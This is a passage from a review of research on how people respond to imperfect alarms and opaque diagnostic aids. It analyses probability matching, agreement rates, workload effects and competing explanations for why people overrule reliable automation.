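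One would expect a difference in this direction. If nothing distinguishes one alarm from another, a person has good reason to treat them all alike. But someone who can check each alarm and acts only on the true ones will have a response rate equal to the share that are true. Her response rate will be the same as that of someone who matches by guessing, even though she makes no errors. A low share of all-or-none responders in a study with checkable alarms is therefore poor evidence that the others were guessing.

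The 52% is the highest figure in the review, so even among people who couldn't check, a large share still varied their responses. The comparison is also between separate studies, which may have differed in other ways besides whether people could check. And the review covered only alarms that were true 50% to 75% of the time. At the lower end of that range, if ignoring a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one, an operator loses nothing by mixing responses. Real alarms are often true much less than half the time, and then how bad each error is matters a great deal.

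### Workload

Bliss's dissertation found that the difficulty of the main task changed response rates "modestly but significantly". In a later experiment, reported in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) had 30 students perform a tracking task and a resource-management task on one screen while alarms about two engines appeared on another, at a right angle to the first. During the first and last quarters of each 30-minute session, the students had to track by hand and deal with failing pumps. In between, an autopilot did the tracking and no pumps failed.

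The students responded to 51% of the alarms in the easy periods and 40% in the hard ones. The threshold formula predicts this difference if responding has a greater downside when the other tasks are demanding. Fatigue or practice is a less likely explanation because the hard periods came both first and last.

Unlike in the container task, responding to an alarm here meant choosing to check it. The students pressed a key to see the engines' oil temperature and pressure, and only then chose whether to reset the system. Eighteen of the 100 alarms in each session were true, and the experimenter told the students this share beforehand. When all the alarms looked and sounded alike, the students responded to 54% of them, three times the share that were true, so they were clearly not matching their response rate to that share, at least on average.

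Whether they responded too often depends on the scoring, which had two stages:

| | Real problem | No problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the alarm | −3 | +1 |
| Looking at the engine data | +1 | −1 |
| Then resetting the system | +2 | −1 |
| Then cancelling | −3 | +1 |

If we count only the first stage, looking is worthwhile when more than a third of the alarms are true. Only 18% were, so on that basis the students should have ignored them all. But a student who looked could also earn points in the second stage. If she always read the engine data correctly, she would earn a total of three points for looking at a true alarm and zero for looking at a false one. The threshold would then fall to one in seven, or about 14%. She would earn 54 points per session by looking at every alarm and 28 by ignoring them all. At their average response rates, the students would have earned about 44.

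By this calculation, the students checked too few alarms, although the share they checked was three times the share that were true. But this conclusion is fragile, because checking all 100 alarms gains only 26 points over checking none, and the engine score doesn't include the harm that each look did to the other tasks. If each look lowered the score on those tasks by more than about a quarter of a point, the best policy would again be to ignore every alarm. The students competed for a $10 prize for the best performance, but it isn't clear how much each task counted towards it.

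### Urgency

The dissertation also found that the urgency of an alarm had a modest effect on response rates. If a red alarm signals a more dangerous problem than a green one, ignoring it risks a larger loss, so an operator should act on some red alarms that she would ignore if they were green, even if both are equally likely to be true. But if the red alarms in the experiment carried no extra points or penalties, the students gained nothing by favouring them.

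Students could also have reached an intermediate response rate without guessing by using the urgency of the alarms. If the three levels were equally common, a student who acted only on red alarms would respond to 33% of all alarms, and one who acted on red and yellow alarms would respond to 67%. These rates are fairly close to the 25% and 75% that matching predicts. But urgency had only a modest effect, so few students can have followed such a strict rule.

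Colours and sounds have a larger effect when they show how likely an alarm is to be true. In one of two sessions, Bustamante and Bliss's students used a system with two kinds of alarm. A yellow circle with the word "WARNING" and a low tone meant a 5% chance of a real problem, and a red circle with "DANGER" and a higher tone meant an 88% chance. The students responded to 80% of the true alarms and 27% of the false ones with this system, compared with 56% and 54% when every alarm was the same. The improvement for true alarms was greater under high workload.

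The red alarms were both more urgent and more often true, so the experiment can't fully separate the two influences. Bustamante and Bliss rely on work by Burt and colleagues (1999), which suggested that the share of true alarms matters much more to people than how urgent the alarms seem. The modest effect of urgency in Bliss's dissertation fits this. The students still looked at about 22 false alarms per session. If they had responded to every red alarm and no yellow ones, they would have looked at only two false alarms and caught 14 of the 18 real problems.

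## How people agree with a diagnosis they cannot check

A person who ignores an alarm may be busy with something else. Being busy is less likely to explain why someone overrules a diagnosis, because she must enter an answer either way. If she cannot see the raw data, how often she agrees with the aid is therefore fairly direct evidence of how she uses it.

### Wiegmann's study of agreement

Several later researchers cite Wiegmann's *Agreeing with Automated Diagnostic Aids* (2002) on how people respond to a diagnosis they cannot check. Participants in the study used an aid that was right 80% of the time. The main result, according to Swanson's *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (2010), was that those who agreed with the aid most of the time were about 80% accurate themselves and did better than a group who agreed less often.

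If nobody could tell when the aid was wrong, the difference in accuracy between the groups follows arithmetically from how often each group agreed with it, and is not separate evidence that agreeing helps. Even someone who agrees on 95% of trials can expect to be right on only 77%, which suggests that the first group agreed on nearly every trial. Accuracy is more useful as a check on whether the aid was really opaque. A participant who overruled it on 20% of trials should have been right on about 68%. If she was right on many more, she had probably found some clue to the aid's errors.

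The second group's strategy is less clear. Bartlett and McCarley cite the study as a case of probability matching, but Swanson reports only that these participants agreed less often. They could have been matching, or they could have agreed about half the time, which would make them right on about 50% of trials. Swanson gives neither their accuracy nor the number of people in each group, so her summary fits both possibilities. It is stronger evidence that people differ in how often they agree than that those who sometimes disagree are matching.

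Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, also cite Wiegmann when they treat agreement with an aid's advice as a measure of how much people depend on it, and when they note that this dependence may change with how obvious the aid's errors are. If people cannot see the data behind an aid, its errors can become obvious only after the decision, when they learn the right answer. So people who get feedback after each trial may use the same aid differently from people who get none.

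An earlier paper by Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang (2001) cannot yet count as evidence about opaque aids. Swanson cites it among studies in which people used an aid less than they should have because it sometimes failed. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, groups it with research on an aid's error rate rather than the kind or timing of its errors. Neither account specifies whether the users could see raw data. If they could, some of their disagreement with the aid may have come from their own reading of that data.

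### What an average agreement rate can hide

A group's average agreement rate can equal the aid's reliability even if nobody is matching. If an aid is right 80% of the time, a group made up entirely of matchers would average 80% agreement. So would a group in which 60% of people always agree with the aid and the other 40% ignore it and answer at random, agreeing half the time by chance.

The two groups would differ in how much agreement rates vary from person to person. If everyone has an 80% chance of agreeing with the aid on each trial, their observed rates will still differ a little by chance. After 20 trials, the standard deviation, which measures how far individual rates typically lie from the average, would be about nine percentage points. It would be much larger in a group of people whose chances of agreeing differ widely.

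| Group with an average agreement rate of 80% | Standard deviation, 20 trials | Standard deviation, 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone matches | 9 points | 4 points |
| Individual rates spread evenly from 60% to 100% | 14 points | 12 points |
| 60% always agree, 40% answer at random | 25 points | 25 points |
| 80% always agree, 20% never agree | 40 points | 40 points |

More trials shrink the chance variation but not the real differences between people. Let m be the average agreement rate, n the number of trials per person, and V the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of people's underlying rates. If each person's answers are independent from trial to trial, the variance of the observed rates will be

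variance of observed rates = m(1 − m)/n + V(1 − 1/n)

The first term is what chance alone would produce if everyone had the same underlying rate. When a study reports the average, the standard deviation and the number of trials, one can solve for V, which shows how much people's underlying rates differed.

Classifying any one person takes more trials. After 20 trials, about 96% of matchers would have agreed with the aid 13 to 19 times (65% to 95%). About one matcher in five would have agreed at least 18 times, and so would meet the 90% criterion that Manzey and colleagues used to identify all-or-none responders to alarms. After 100 trials, only about 0.6% of matchers would meet it. A researcher who sorted people into strategies after 20 trials would misclassify many of them, even if every person used one strategy throughout.

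### Testing for matching in reported data

Spain and Bliss designed their experiment for another purpose, but they reported the figures needed for this test. After their 41 students glimpsed each radar image, the aid displayed 75%, 50% or 25% confidence that a target was present, and targets really were present at those rates. For some students the aid was an "expert" system with sophisticated algorithms, and for others it was an obsolete "novice" system. At each level of confidence, each student completed 24 trials with clear images and 24 with poor ones.

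With poor images, the novice aid and 75% confidence, students reported a target on an average of 17.82 of the 24 trials (74%), almost exactly what matching predicts.

The students saw an image on every trial, but they seem to have learned almost nothing from the poor ones. At 75% confidence, students with the novice aid reported a target on 74% of the trials that had none. Since 18 of the 24 trials had a target, their total implies that they also reported one on about 74% of those trials. With the expert aid, students reported a target on 87% of the trials without one and about 84% of the trials with one. When the images were clear, the rates were 63% and about 81%. Students with poor images were therefore nearly in the position of an operator with an opaque aid, though some of them may have believed that they could see something.

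The table compares the standard deviations that Spain and Bliss reported for the poor images with those that chance would produce if every student in a group had the same underlying rate. All figures except the percentages are numbers of trials out of 24.

| Aid and stated confidence | Average number of "target" answers | Reported standard deviation | Expected if everyone had the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
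| Expert, 75% | 20.34 | 3.76 | 1.76 |
| Novice, 75% | 17.82 | 4.47 | 2.14 |
| Expert, 50% | 15.74 | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| Novice, 50% | 12.81 | 4.05 | 2.44 |
| Expert, 25% | 8.95 | 4.52 | 2.37 |
| Novice, 25% | 10.09 | 4.72 | 2.42 |

The students differed from one another much more than if they had all been matching. In the row where the average looks like perfect matching, the reported standard deviation is about twice what matching would produce. If roughly 20 students had each answered "target" with a probability of 74%, their standard deviation would have exceeded even three trials less than 1% of the time.

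However, they differed less than they would have in the most extreme alternative, where every student with the novice aid answered "target" on either all 24 trials or none. The standard deviation in the 75% row would then have been about 10.5. If about half had always answered "target" and the rest had flipped a coin, it would have been about 6.2. The reported 4.47 is below both figures but above the 2.14 expected from matching. Solving for V gives underlying rates with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points.

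Many groups of students could have produced those numbers. The students' rates may have been spread broadly around 74%, with a fair number of people close to matching. Or three in ten students may have answered "target" every time, while the rest did so on about 63% of trials. That group would have the same average as the real one and nearly the same standard deviation, but nobody in it would match. Telling these possibilities apart would require each student's rate, or at least a chart of how many students had each rate.

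Even individual rates would leave some doubt about why the students differed. They may have differed in how they treated a 75% probability, or in how readily they took a blur for a target. Only an experiment with no image would rule out the second explanation.

### Patterns within one person's answers

A person whose true agreement rate is 80% may not be choosing at random on each trial, although the usual account of matching assumes this. Suppose the valve technician learns after each valve whether her device was right, and overrules it only on the trial after each of its errors. The device is wrong on 20% of valves, so she will overrule it on about 20%, and her agreement rate will equal its reliability even though she never tried to match it. If the errors come in random order, she will also be as accurate as a random matcher, so an experimenter could distinguish the two policies only by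 checking whether her overrulings tend to follow the device's errors.

She could also reach 80% agreement by accepting every "sound" answer and only 60% of the "faulty" ones, if the two were equally common. She might do this because she dislikes scrapping valves, and she might have no general tendency to match. Measuring her agreement rate separately for each answer would reveal this pattern.

Group averages can also mislead about how people change over time. If ten people start out matching and each switches at a different time to agreeing on every trial, the group's average will rise gradually from 80% to 100%. That rise would suggest slow learning, although each person changed policy all at once.

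An effect can even reverse within a session. *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009) describes a 200-trial luggage-screening experiment by Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007). When the automated adviser was 70% reliable, participants at first complied more with an "expert" system than with a "novice" one, but by the end they complied more with the novice. An average for the whole session might have shown little difference between the systems.

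Sanchez addressed this problem in an experiment with a simulated agricultural vehicle and an imperfect collision-avoidance system. Participants pressed a key that showed they were not relying on the system. Besides overall totals, he compared how many did so before and after each system error. How their reliance changed over time depended on whether the errors were misses or false alarms, and on whether an alarm was sounding. Recording the same data for an opaque aid would show whether people who seem to be matching are in fact reacting to its most recent mistake.

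### Confidence, skill and estimates of reliability

Once an experimenter knows who always agreed and who didn't, they can compare the two groups in other ways. For example, participants could rate their confidence, their skill at the task and the aid's reliability. Even if those who always agreed give higher ratings on all three, the ratings alone don't establish that their confidence or their good opinion of the aid made them agree.

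People's confidence could easily result from their strategy. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, someone who always agrees will be told she is right on about 80% of trials, while a matcher, who agrees on only 80% of trials, will be told this on about 68%. If both rate their confidence at the end, the first has good reason to give a higher rating, even if they were equally confident at the start. She may also conclude that she is more skilled, although she only copied the aid's answers.

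Estimates of reliability have a similar problem, because people's opinions change as they use the aid. Swanson cites Wiegmann's 2002 study, among others, for the finding that people initially expect an aid to outperform them, even when they know it is imperfect. This expectation can last until the aid's first error. A rating at the end of the session may therefore differ a good deal from what the person believed while making most of her decisions. Sanchez also found that participants rated their trust and the aid's reliability lower when errors were more recent. If participants saw the errors in different orders, the order could affect both their ratings and how often they agreed with the aid, without either one causing the other.

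Self-rated skill is especially hard to interpret when the aid is opaque. Spain describes work by Lee and Moray (1994), who found that the best predictor of people's use of automatic control in a simulated juice plant was how their trust in the automation compared with their confidence in their own manual control. That comparison makes sense in the plant, because some people may be better than others at running it by hand. But a technician who knows nothing about a valve cannot be good at judging it. If she overrules the device because she rates her own skill highly, she must either be mistaken about the task or believe that she has noticed a pattern in the errors.

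Researchers sometimes infer trust from the behaviour they want it to explain. Spain objects to this in McGuirl and Sarter's (2006) study of pilots in icy conditions, where they took more appropriate compliance as a sign of better-judged trust. He points out that trust is an attitude and compliance a behaviour, and that the two don't always go together. An operator might agree with an aid she distrusts because she has no better information, as is the case for someone using an opaque aid that is right 60% of the time.

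A person's behaviour also doesn't always show which strategy she thinks is best. In *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2009), many matchers rated maximizing as the better strategy once someone had described it to them. A questionnaire that described the strategies might therefore record an opinion that the participant didn't have during the task.

Small samples add to these problems. If everyone in an experiment were matching, their agreement rates would differ only by chance. An experimenter who compared those rates with three unrelated ratings, each at the usual 5% significance level, would still have about a 14% chance of finding at least one false link.

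To find out whether an opinion about the aid causes agreement, an experimenter has to change the opinion and see whether agreement changes too. Spain describes an experiment by Mayer (2008) in which written descriptions led participants in a simulated warehouse to expect high, standard or low performance from an automated system. Those who expected it to perform well relied on it more, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment. Expectations can therefore influence how much people use an aid, at least for a while, but this result doesn't show that they explain why one person always agrees with an opaque aid and another overrules it on every fifth trial.

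## Why people match probabilities instead of maximizing

The main explanations for why people sometimes overrule a good aid come from experiments with lights, dice and spinners instead of aids. *Maximizing as satisficing* (Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell, 2020) describes a classic economic view that matching is simply a mistake, and cites Vulkan's review *An economist's perspective on probability matching* (2000) as an example.

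But calling it a mistake doesn't explain why so many people make it. They may not realize that maximizing works better. They may carry the proportion of outcomes they expect straight over to their choices. They may be looking for a pattern, or they may dislike a policy that is certain to produce errors. Several of these explanations could apply to the same person.

### Not seeing that maximizing pays more

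In *Probability matching and statistical naïveté*, Barlow, Doan and colleagues (2025) ran three online experiments with 907 Americans and registered their plans in advance. The game was much like the cup game described earlier, but here a player called Pat looked for 25-cent coins under green and purple cups. A spinner with seven green sections and three purple ones had determined where each coin went, and nothing about a pair of cups indicated which one hid the coin.

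Participants first chose a cup for Pat in every pair. They then saw three strategies that other players had supposedly used: ten greens, seven greens and three purples, and five of each. For each strategy, they estimated how many quarters people would find on average.

Finding the right answers takes a little arithmetic. Someone who picks green seven times and purple three times can expect 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 quarters from the greens and 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 from the purples, for a total of 5.8. Someone who picks green all ten times can expect 10 × 0.7 = 7, and someone who picks each color five times can expect 5. The same arithmetic applies to an operator whose aid is right 70% of the time.

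The researchers counted anyone who chose six to eight greens as a matcher and anyone who chose nine or ten as a maximizer. The table gives the two groups' average estimates in the first two experiments, which had 226 and 228 participants.

| Strategy | Correct average | Matchers, experiment 1 | Maximizers, experiment 1 | Matchers, experiment 2 | Maximizers, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
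| Ten greens | 7.0 | 5.98 | 6.86 | 6.04 | 6.70 |
| Seven greens, three purples | 5.8 | 5.87 | 5.18 | 5.77 | 5.39 |
| Five of each | 5.0 | 4.46 | 3.75 | 4.35 | 3.86 |

Matchers judged the value of their own strategy almost perfectly, but they undervalued maximizing by about one coin, so the two strategies looked equally good to them. Only 31% of matchers in the first experiment and 33% in the second ranked all three strategies correctly, compared with 76% and 68% of maximizers. So even some maximizers did not understand why their strategy was better.

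The third experiment suggests that matchers already misjudged the payouts before choosing, rather than misjudging them afterward to defend their choice of seven greens. Half of the 453 participants estimated the payouts before choosing anything, and their average estimates did not differ reliably from those of people who had chosen first.

The same experiment also produced the best evidence against naïveté as a full explanation. Half the participants saw the strategies before choosing. They were more likely to maximize, but matching was still their most common response. The other half chose for Pat, estimated the payouts, and then chose again for a second player. Among those who had matched for Pat, people who ranked the strategies correctly were more likely to switch to maximizing than people who didn't, but most of those who ranked them correctly kept matching. Some may have ranked them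 correctly by luck, but a person who believes that ten greens pay more and still recommends seven must have another reason for matching.

Evidence on education is mixed too. Barlow and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Corser and colleagues in which people who were better with numbers preferred maximizing. But *To maximize or randomize?*, an experiment on financial decisions, found that people who had taken probability and statistics classes randomized more often, which the researchers had not expected. Some of its games were designed to make randomizing the better behaviour under an evolutionary model, so the experiment doesn't cleanly test whether people understand the light experiment.

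The explanation is also incomplete. If matching and maximizing seem to do equally well, that explains why a person wouldn't avoid matching, but not why she would choose it. Something else has to make seven greens and three purples seem like the natural answer.

### Turning an expected proportion into choices

The explanation usually proposed is expectation matching, which *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* describes as a shortcut. People understand that an outcome with a probability of 0.7 will occur about seven times in ten. They then predict that outcome about seven times in ten, without working out whether another strategy would be better. In effect, they answer the easier question of how often the outcome will occur rather than how often they should predict it.

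Barlow and colleagues summarize an experiment in which James and Koehler (2011) tested whether people match because they think about the total they expect over several rounds. Some people played ten rounds of one game, such as ten spins of the same spinner. Others played ten different games with the same odds, such as one with a die and another with a spinner. Adding up results across ten unrelated games is less natural than expecting "seven greens" from ten spins. People matched less when the games were different, although the best strategy was the same.

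A difference between Barlow and colleagues' own experiments might have a similar cause. In the first, participants clicked a colour for each pair of cups, and 43% matched while 45% maximized. In the second, they typed how many greens and how many purples Pat should choose, and 62% matched while only 19% maximized. The researchers changed the format because some maximizers in the first experiment may have been careless, since clicking straight down one column takes the least effort. But typing a number of greens is very close to predicting how many greens there will be, which could have pushed people towards matching.

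Other evidence suggests people can overcome the shortcut by thinking about it. Ellerby and Tunney (2017), in *The Effects of Heuristics and Apophenia on Probabilistic Choice*, describe a 2010 study by Koehler and James in which 74% of people who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test maximized, compared with 11% of those who scored low. The test measures how well people override a wrong first answer. Koehler and James argued that matching comes to mind more easily than maximizing, and many people would prefer maximizing if they thought of it. Their participants were more likely to maximize after comparing the two strategies.

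This is probably not the whole explanation, because participants in Barlow and colleagues' third experiment saw ten greens on the screen and most still didn't adopt that strategy. Time to think may not be enough either. Schulze and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Schulze and Newell in which small groups hardly matched at all when predicting rolls of a die whose colours they knew. Individuals given extra time to reflect did not show the same improvement. Perhaps people need someone else to point out the mistake, or to defend maximizing when they doubt it.

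Jones and Liverant (1960), whom Ellerby and Tunney cite, found that children aged four to six maximized more than children aged nine to eleven, who tended to match. This does not fit easily with any account in which matching is the effortless response. If maximizing required careful deliberation, the older children should have maximized more. The younger children may have simply repeated whatever choice had recently succeeded, but adults could also maximize that way.

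Ellerby and Tunney (2019), in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, suggest that probability matching, though a poor shortcut, comes naturally because it once worked well. In their example, one patch of forest produces seven items of food a day and another produces three, and a forager can visit only one patch each day. Food that nobody picks stays there. The richer patch is the better choice on the first two days, but by the third it has seven items and the poorer one has nine. If the forager can carry at most ten items, the best plan settles into a cycle of seven visits to the richer patch for every three to the poorer.

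Sixty people then played a game in which rewards accumulated in this way. Those who went by intuition and those who used a deliberate strategy made increasingly similar choices, whereas in the light experiment the two approaches lead to different results. This is consistent with intuition being better suited to foraging than to fixed odds, though it can't show how the intuition arose. An aid's errors don't accumulate as the rewards in this game did, so a device that has been right on 20 valves in a row is no more likely to be wrong on the next one.

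### Looking for patterns

People may also vary their choices because they are trying to predict every outcome. If a green light comes on 70% of the time, any pattern that could explain the lights must be about 70% green. Someone who tries one such pattern after another will therefore choose green about 70% of the time, even if she isn't trying to match. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* adds that series of independent outcomes are rare in everyday life, so looking for a pattern is often sensible.

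The best evidence that people match because they are looking for a pattern comes from a 2008 experiment by Gaissmaier and Schooler. In one half of the task the outcomes were random, and in the other they repeated a fixed sequence. People who matched in the random half were more likely to find the sequence in the other. In a 1955 study by Goodnow, participants matched when she told them to search for a principle, but chose the likelier option more often than matching would predict when the task looked like gambling. In *To maximize or randomize?*, there was no pattern to find, but people who thought they had found one randomized more.

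Schulze and colleagues adapted the two-part task and compared 81 people working alone with 27 groups of three. In the random half, the groups did as well as the best individuals. In the other half, where a sequence of 12 outcomes repeated 24 times, they did no better than the average individual. In recordings of their discussions, groups that missed the sequence tended to accept maximizing as good enough and stop searching, which may explain the result. One participant remarked that even if there was a pattern over 50 outcomes, they couldn't have worked it out. People can therefore maximize because they have given up looking for a pattern, as well as because they understand the odds.

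Other results count against pattern search as the main cause of matching. People match even in games like Pat's, where they make all their choices at once, without seeing any outcomes first. According to Barlow and colleagues, a 2009 experiment by Koehler and James found about as much matching when people could not detect patterns as when they could.

Ellerby and Tunney tried to change people's belief in patterns directly. In their first experiment, 120 people predicted which of two coloured bulbs would light up on each of 420 trials and earned two pence for every correct prediction. One bulb had a 70% chance of lighting up and the other 30%. Half the people knew these odds in advance and half had to learn them. Some people in each half also read that the sequence had no pattern. In a second experiment, 60 people could not see individual outcomes and saw only, after every ten predictions,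 how many had been correct. The following averages, inferred from the researchers' figures, show how often people chose the likelier bulb in the last third of the task.

| What participants knew about the sequence | Had to learn the odds | Knew the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Saw every outcome, with no word about patterns | 81% | 94% |
| Saw every outcome and read that there was no pattern | 85% | 91% |
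| Saw only the total after every ten predictions | 82% | 92% |

Knowing the odds clearly affected how often people chose the likelier bulb, but neither attempt to discourage pattern search had a reliable effect. Neither attempt changed how strongly people believed in a pattern, though, so these results can't show whether that belief matters. The evidence that it doesn't matter is correlational. People who believed more strongly in a pattern at the end of the task were no less likely to choose the likelier bulb, after the researchers controlled for how strategically participants had approached the task and whether they knew the odds. Because belief was measured at the end, a participant who had searched for a pattern for 300 trials and then given up would have reported no pattern.

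The instruction that there was no pattern had one small effect. People who read it were somewhat less likely to repeat a choice after a win and change it after a loss. They may have reacted less to the last outcome without choosing the better bulb more often overall.

Ellerby and Tunney found a stronger link with strategy. Participants rated how far they had relied on intuition or strategy, from 1 to 5, and with each point closer to strategy, they chose the likelier bulb about seven percentage points more often. This held in all six groups. Ellerby and Tunney conclude that telling people the odds increased maximizing largely by making them more strategic, but their figures seem to support a smaller role for strategy. Knowing the odds raised the share of better choices by almost ten percentage points on average, and higher strategy ratings accounted for just under three of those points. People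 who had maximized may also have described what they did as a strategy only afterwards.

Another objection to pattern search comes from single decisions, which have no sequence to search. *Choice rates are independent from perceived patterns (when patterns are not obvious)* (2020) defends an earlier finding by Ashby, Konstantinidis and Yechiam. In their 2017 experiment, people who varied their choices from trial to trial also tended to choose a mixture when they set a policy in a single decision. The 2020 paper attributes both to people's uncertainty about what they prefer. That makes sense for someone choosing between gambles, but the valve technician has no such uncertainty if she only wants to label as many valves correctly as she can.

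### Refusing to accept certain errors

A person who always chooses green knows in advance that about three choices in ten will be wrong. Matching seems to leave a chance of getting every choice right. People may reject maximizing because it means giving up on the purple outcomes, even if they suspect it would earn more on average.

When each spin is independent, even someone who cares only about a perfect score should choose green every time instead of matching. The chance that ten guesses of green are all correct is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. The chance that a particular sequence of seven greens and three purples is all correct is 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.2%.

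The preference makes more sense if people take the odds too literally. Suppose a player believes that exactly three of the ten quarters are under purple cups. Under this belief, guessing green every time is certain to produce exactly three errors. Guessing seven greens and three purples has a one in 120 chance of being entirely correct, because there are 120 ways to place three purples among ten cups. Matching still earns only 5.8 quarters on average, but the player can hope to win all ten, which is impossible by maximizing. People may take a figure like "right on 80 of every 100" just as literally. The technician may think that always agreeing with the device guarantees exactly 20 errors, and she may hope to find them.

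Her training could strengthen that hope. People who diagnose individual cases for a living tend to assume that every wrong answer had a cause that a better judge would have found. To them, accepting errors on 20 valves in 100 looks like negligence. Taking a statistical approach means accepting that some errors are unavoidable, and it leads to fewer errors because people don't try to predict the ones they can't.

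There is little direct evidence for this explanation. Schulze and colleagues counted how often their groups talked about accepting the losses that come with maximizing. They found 24 such statements among more than 18,000, from 14 of the 27 groups. One participant said that it made sense always to press the button for the likelier position and forgo the 40% they would lose. Explicit suggestions to maximize were more common, with 222 statements from 24 groups. Some groups evidently did see losses as something they had to accept, but the statements about accepting losses came from people arguing for maximizing. They don't establish that those who matched did so because they couldn't accept the losses.

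Matchers make more errors than maximizers. A dislike of errors could therefore lead to matching only if people overlooked this, or if they minded errors they had accepted in advance more than those they had tried to avoid. If they overlooked it, this explanation depends on the same misunderstanding of payouts that Barlow and colleagues found.

### Money, feedback and practice

All of these tendencies can weaken with experience. Ellerby and Tunney cite three studies in which fewer people matched when correct predictions earned more money, and others in which people came close to maximizing over as many as 1,000 trials. In a 1959 study by Neimark and Shuford, people chose the likelier option more often if they could look back at earlier outcomes or had to estimate how often each outcome had occurred. Fantino and Esfandiari (2002) found a similar improvement when they asked participants, midway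 through, to recommend a strategy to someone else.

Learning from results alone is slow because chance can easily hide the advantage of maximizing. When one outcome occurs 70% of the time and the other 30%, a maximizer gets only about 1.2 more predictions right in every ten than a matcher does, and chance typically moves either score by about 1.5. In Ellerby and Tunney's experiments, a maximizer would have earned £5.88 on average and a matcher £4.87, a difference of about a quarter of a penny per prediction. Some participants may have noticed the difference and found it too small to bother with.

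Experience did not fully make up for ignorance of the odds. People who had to learn the odds from experience chose the better bulb 79% of the time in the last ten of the 420 trials, while people who knew the odds from the start chose it 85% of the time in their first ten. By the end, most of these group averages were well above the 70% that strict matching would give, so strict matching does not describe the results after practice well.

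### What each explanation predicts for an opaque aid

Unlike a spinner, an opaque aid offers two proportions for expectation matching. The technician in the standard valve case might expect the device to be right on 80 valves in 100, and overrule it on 20 to match. Or she might expect half of the valves to be faulty, and try to answer "faulty" half the time. The device already gives that answer half the time, so she could match the second expectation by agreeing with it on every valve. Whether the shortcut leads her to disagree with the device therefore depends on whether she thinks about its errors or about the valves.

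Thinking about the valves would also lead her to disagree with the device if the base rate were different. When one valve in ten is faulty, the same device calls 26 in 100 faulty. Someone who wanted about ten "faulty" answers would have to overrule about 16 of those 26 alarms. An experimenter could use batches like this to find out which proportion people have in mind.

In the container task, operators acted on more than 90% of the alarms when 70% were true, but on average they came close to matching when 30% or fewer were true. Matching the share of true alarms can't explain both results. Operators may instead have tried to rework as many containers as were bad. Because the alarm system caught only 80% of the bad containers, an operator who acted only on alarms would have to act on more alarms than were true to reach that number. She would act on about 88% of them when 70% were true, and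 about 38% when 30% were true. That fits the first result better than ordinary matching does, but the second slightly worse. A simpler possibility is that some operators are more willing to follow a warning than to ignore one.

The table shows what each explanation implies if the technician learns that she would label 80 of 100 valves correctly by always agreeing with the aid and 68 by matching.

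| Why she matches | Effect of showing her both scores | What else should increase agreement |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks both policies pay the same | Matching should largely end | Having her work out the scores herself |
| She copies the expected proportion | Matching should fall, but merely mentioning the policy of always agreeing should help nearly as much | Mixing valves from many different devices, so that she doesn't think of one batch |
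| She is looking for a pattern in the errors | Little change, because she hopes to beat 80 | Convincing her that the errors are random |
| She can't accept certain errors | Some change, once she sees that matching makes 32 errors instead of 20 | Telling her that nobody can do better than 80 |

Showing the payoffs would probably reduce matching without ending it. Barlow and colleagues' participants saw the strategies but had to estimate the payouts themselves, so the experiments don't show what people would do if they knew the exact figures. Knowing them should help the many matchers who thought the two strategies paid the same, but it might do less for those who ranked maximizing first and still matched. In two experiments by Newell and colleagues that Barlow and colleagues cite, 64% and 74% of participants picked maximizing as the better strategy when asked, which means many people need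 more than a description of the choice.

People seem more likely to search for patterns in an aid's errors than in a spinner's results. A spinner's results follow no sequence, but a device can fail on damp days or with a certain kind of valve, and an engineer would be right to look for such causes. An operator who gets feedback after every decision also has outcomes in which to look for patterns. If she overrules the aid because she is searching for a pattern, her overrulings should follow some rule she has tried out, and change when the rule fails. They should also become rarer if she stops learning which answers were wrong. Telling her that the errors are random may not work, since a similar statement had little effect on Ellerby and Tunney's participants.

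Someone who overrules the aid because she can't accept guaranteed errors should behave differently. She isn't testing a rule, so her choices need not follow the feedback, and hiding the results should make little difference to her. Being held responsible for errors should matter more. If her employer blames her for every faulty valve that gets through, always agreeing with the aid may feel like doing nothing, even though it is the best she can do. Telling her in advance that 80 correct labels count as a perfect score might raise her agreement rate more than any explanation of the odds.

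## How information about an aid's reliability changes its use

All of the explanations for matching assume that the technician has some figure for how often her device is right. In the valve case, someone told her that it is right on 80 of every 100 valves. She could also have learned this by finding out after each valve whether the device was right. Or the device could display a confidence score with each answer. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) lists the same three influences on people's trust in a model: its stated accuracy, the accuracy they observe, and the confidence score beside each prediction.

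A confidence score can give the user a reason to treat identical answers about two valves differently, because it separates the device's stronger answers from its weaker ones. A reliability figure, whether stated or learned, applies equally to every valve, so it provides no such reason.

### Stated figures

Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) ran an experiment with three groups of 20 people and told one group that false alarms were rarer than they were. Spain cites the experiment as evidence that information about a system can make people comply with it more and lose less trust when it errs. He does not make clear whether the participants could check the alarms.

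A higher response rate after such a message would fit matching and maximizing equally well, since both depend on the share of alarms the operator believes are true. But a maximizer can lose more accuracy if that belief is wrong. Suppose that 25% of alarms are true, that both kinds of error are equally bad, and that the operator is told 60% are true. A matcher would go from acting on 25% of alarms to acting on 60%, and correct decisions per 100 alarms would fall from 62.5 to 45. A maximizer would go from ignoring every alarm to acting on every alarm, and correct decisions would fall from 75 to 25.

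People may also give a stated figure little weight when other information seems relevant. Gilson, Mouloua and Graft (2001), in *Behavioral Influences Of Proximal Alarms*, described a test alarm as true only 50% or 60% of the time on average. They call this its reliability rate, but it is a positive predictive value. The test alarm was on a panel of five to nine alarms, and the others were sometimes active too. Participants' confidence in the test alarm, or their rate of responding to it, ranged from 23% to 97% in proportion to the number of active alarms. The abstract mentions no readings behind the test alarm, so the other alarms may have been the only evidence about it.

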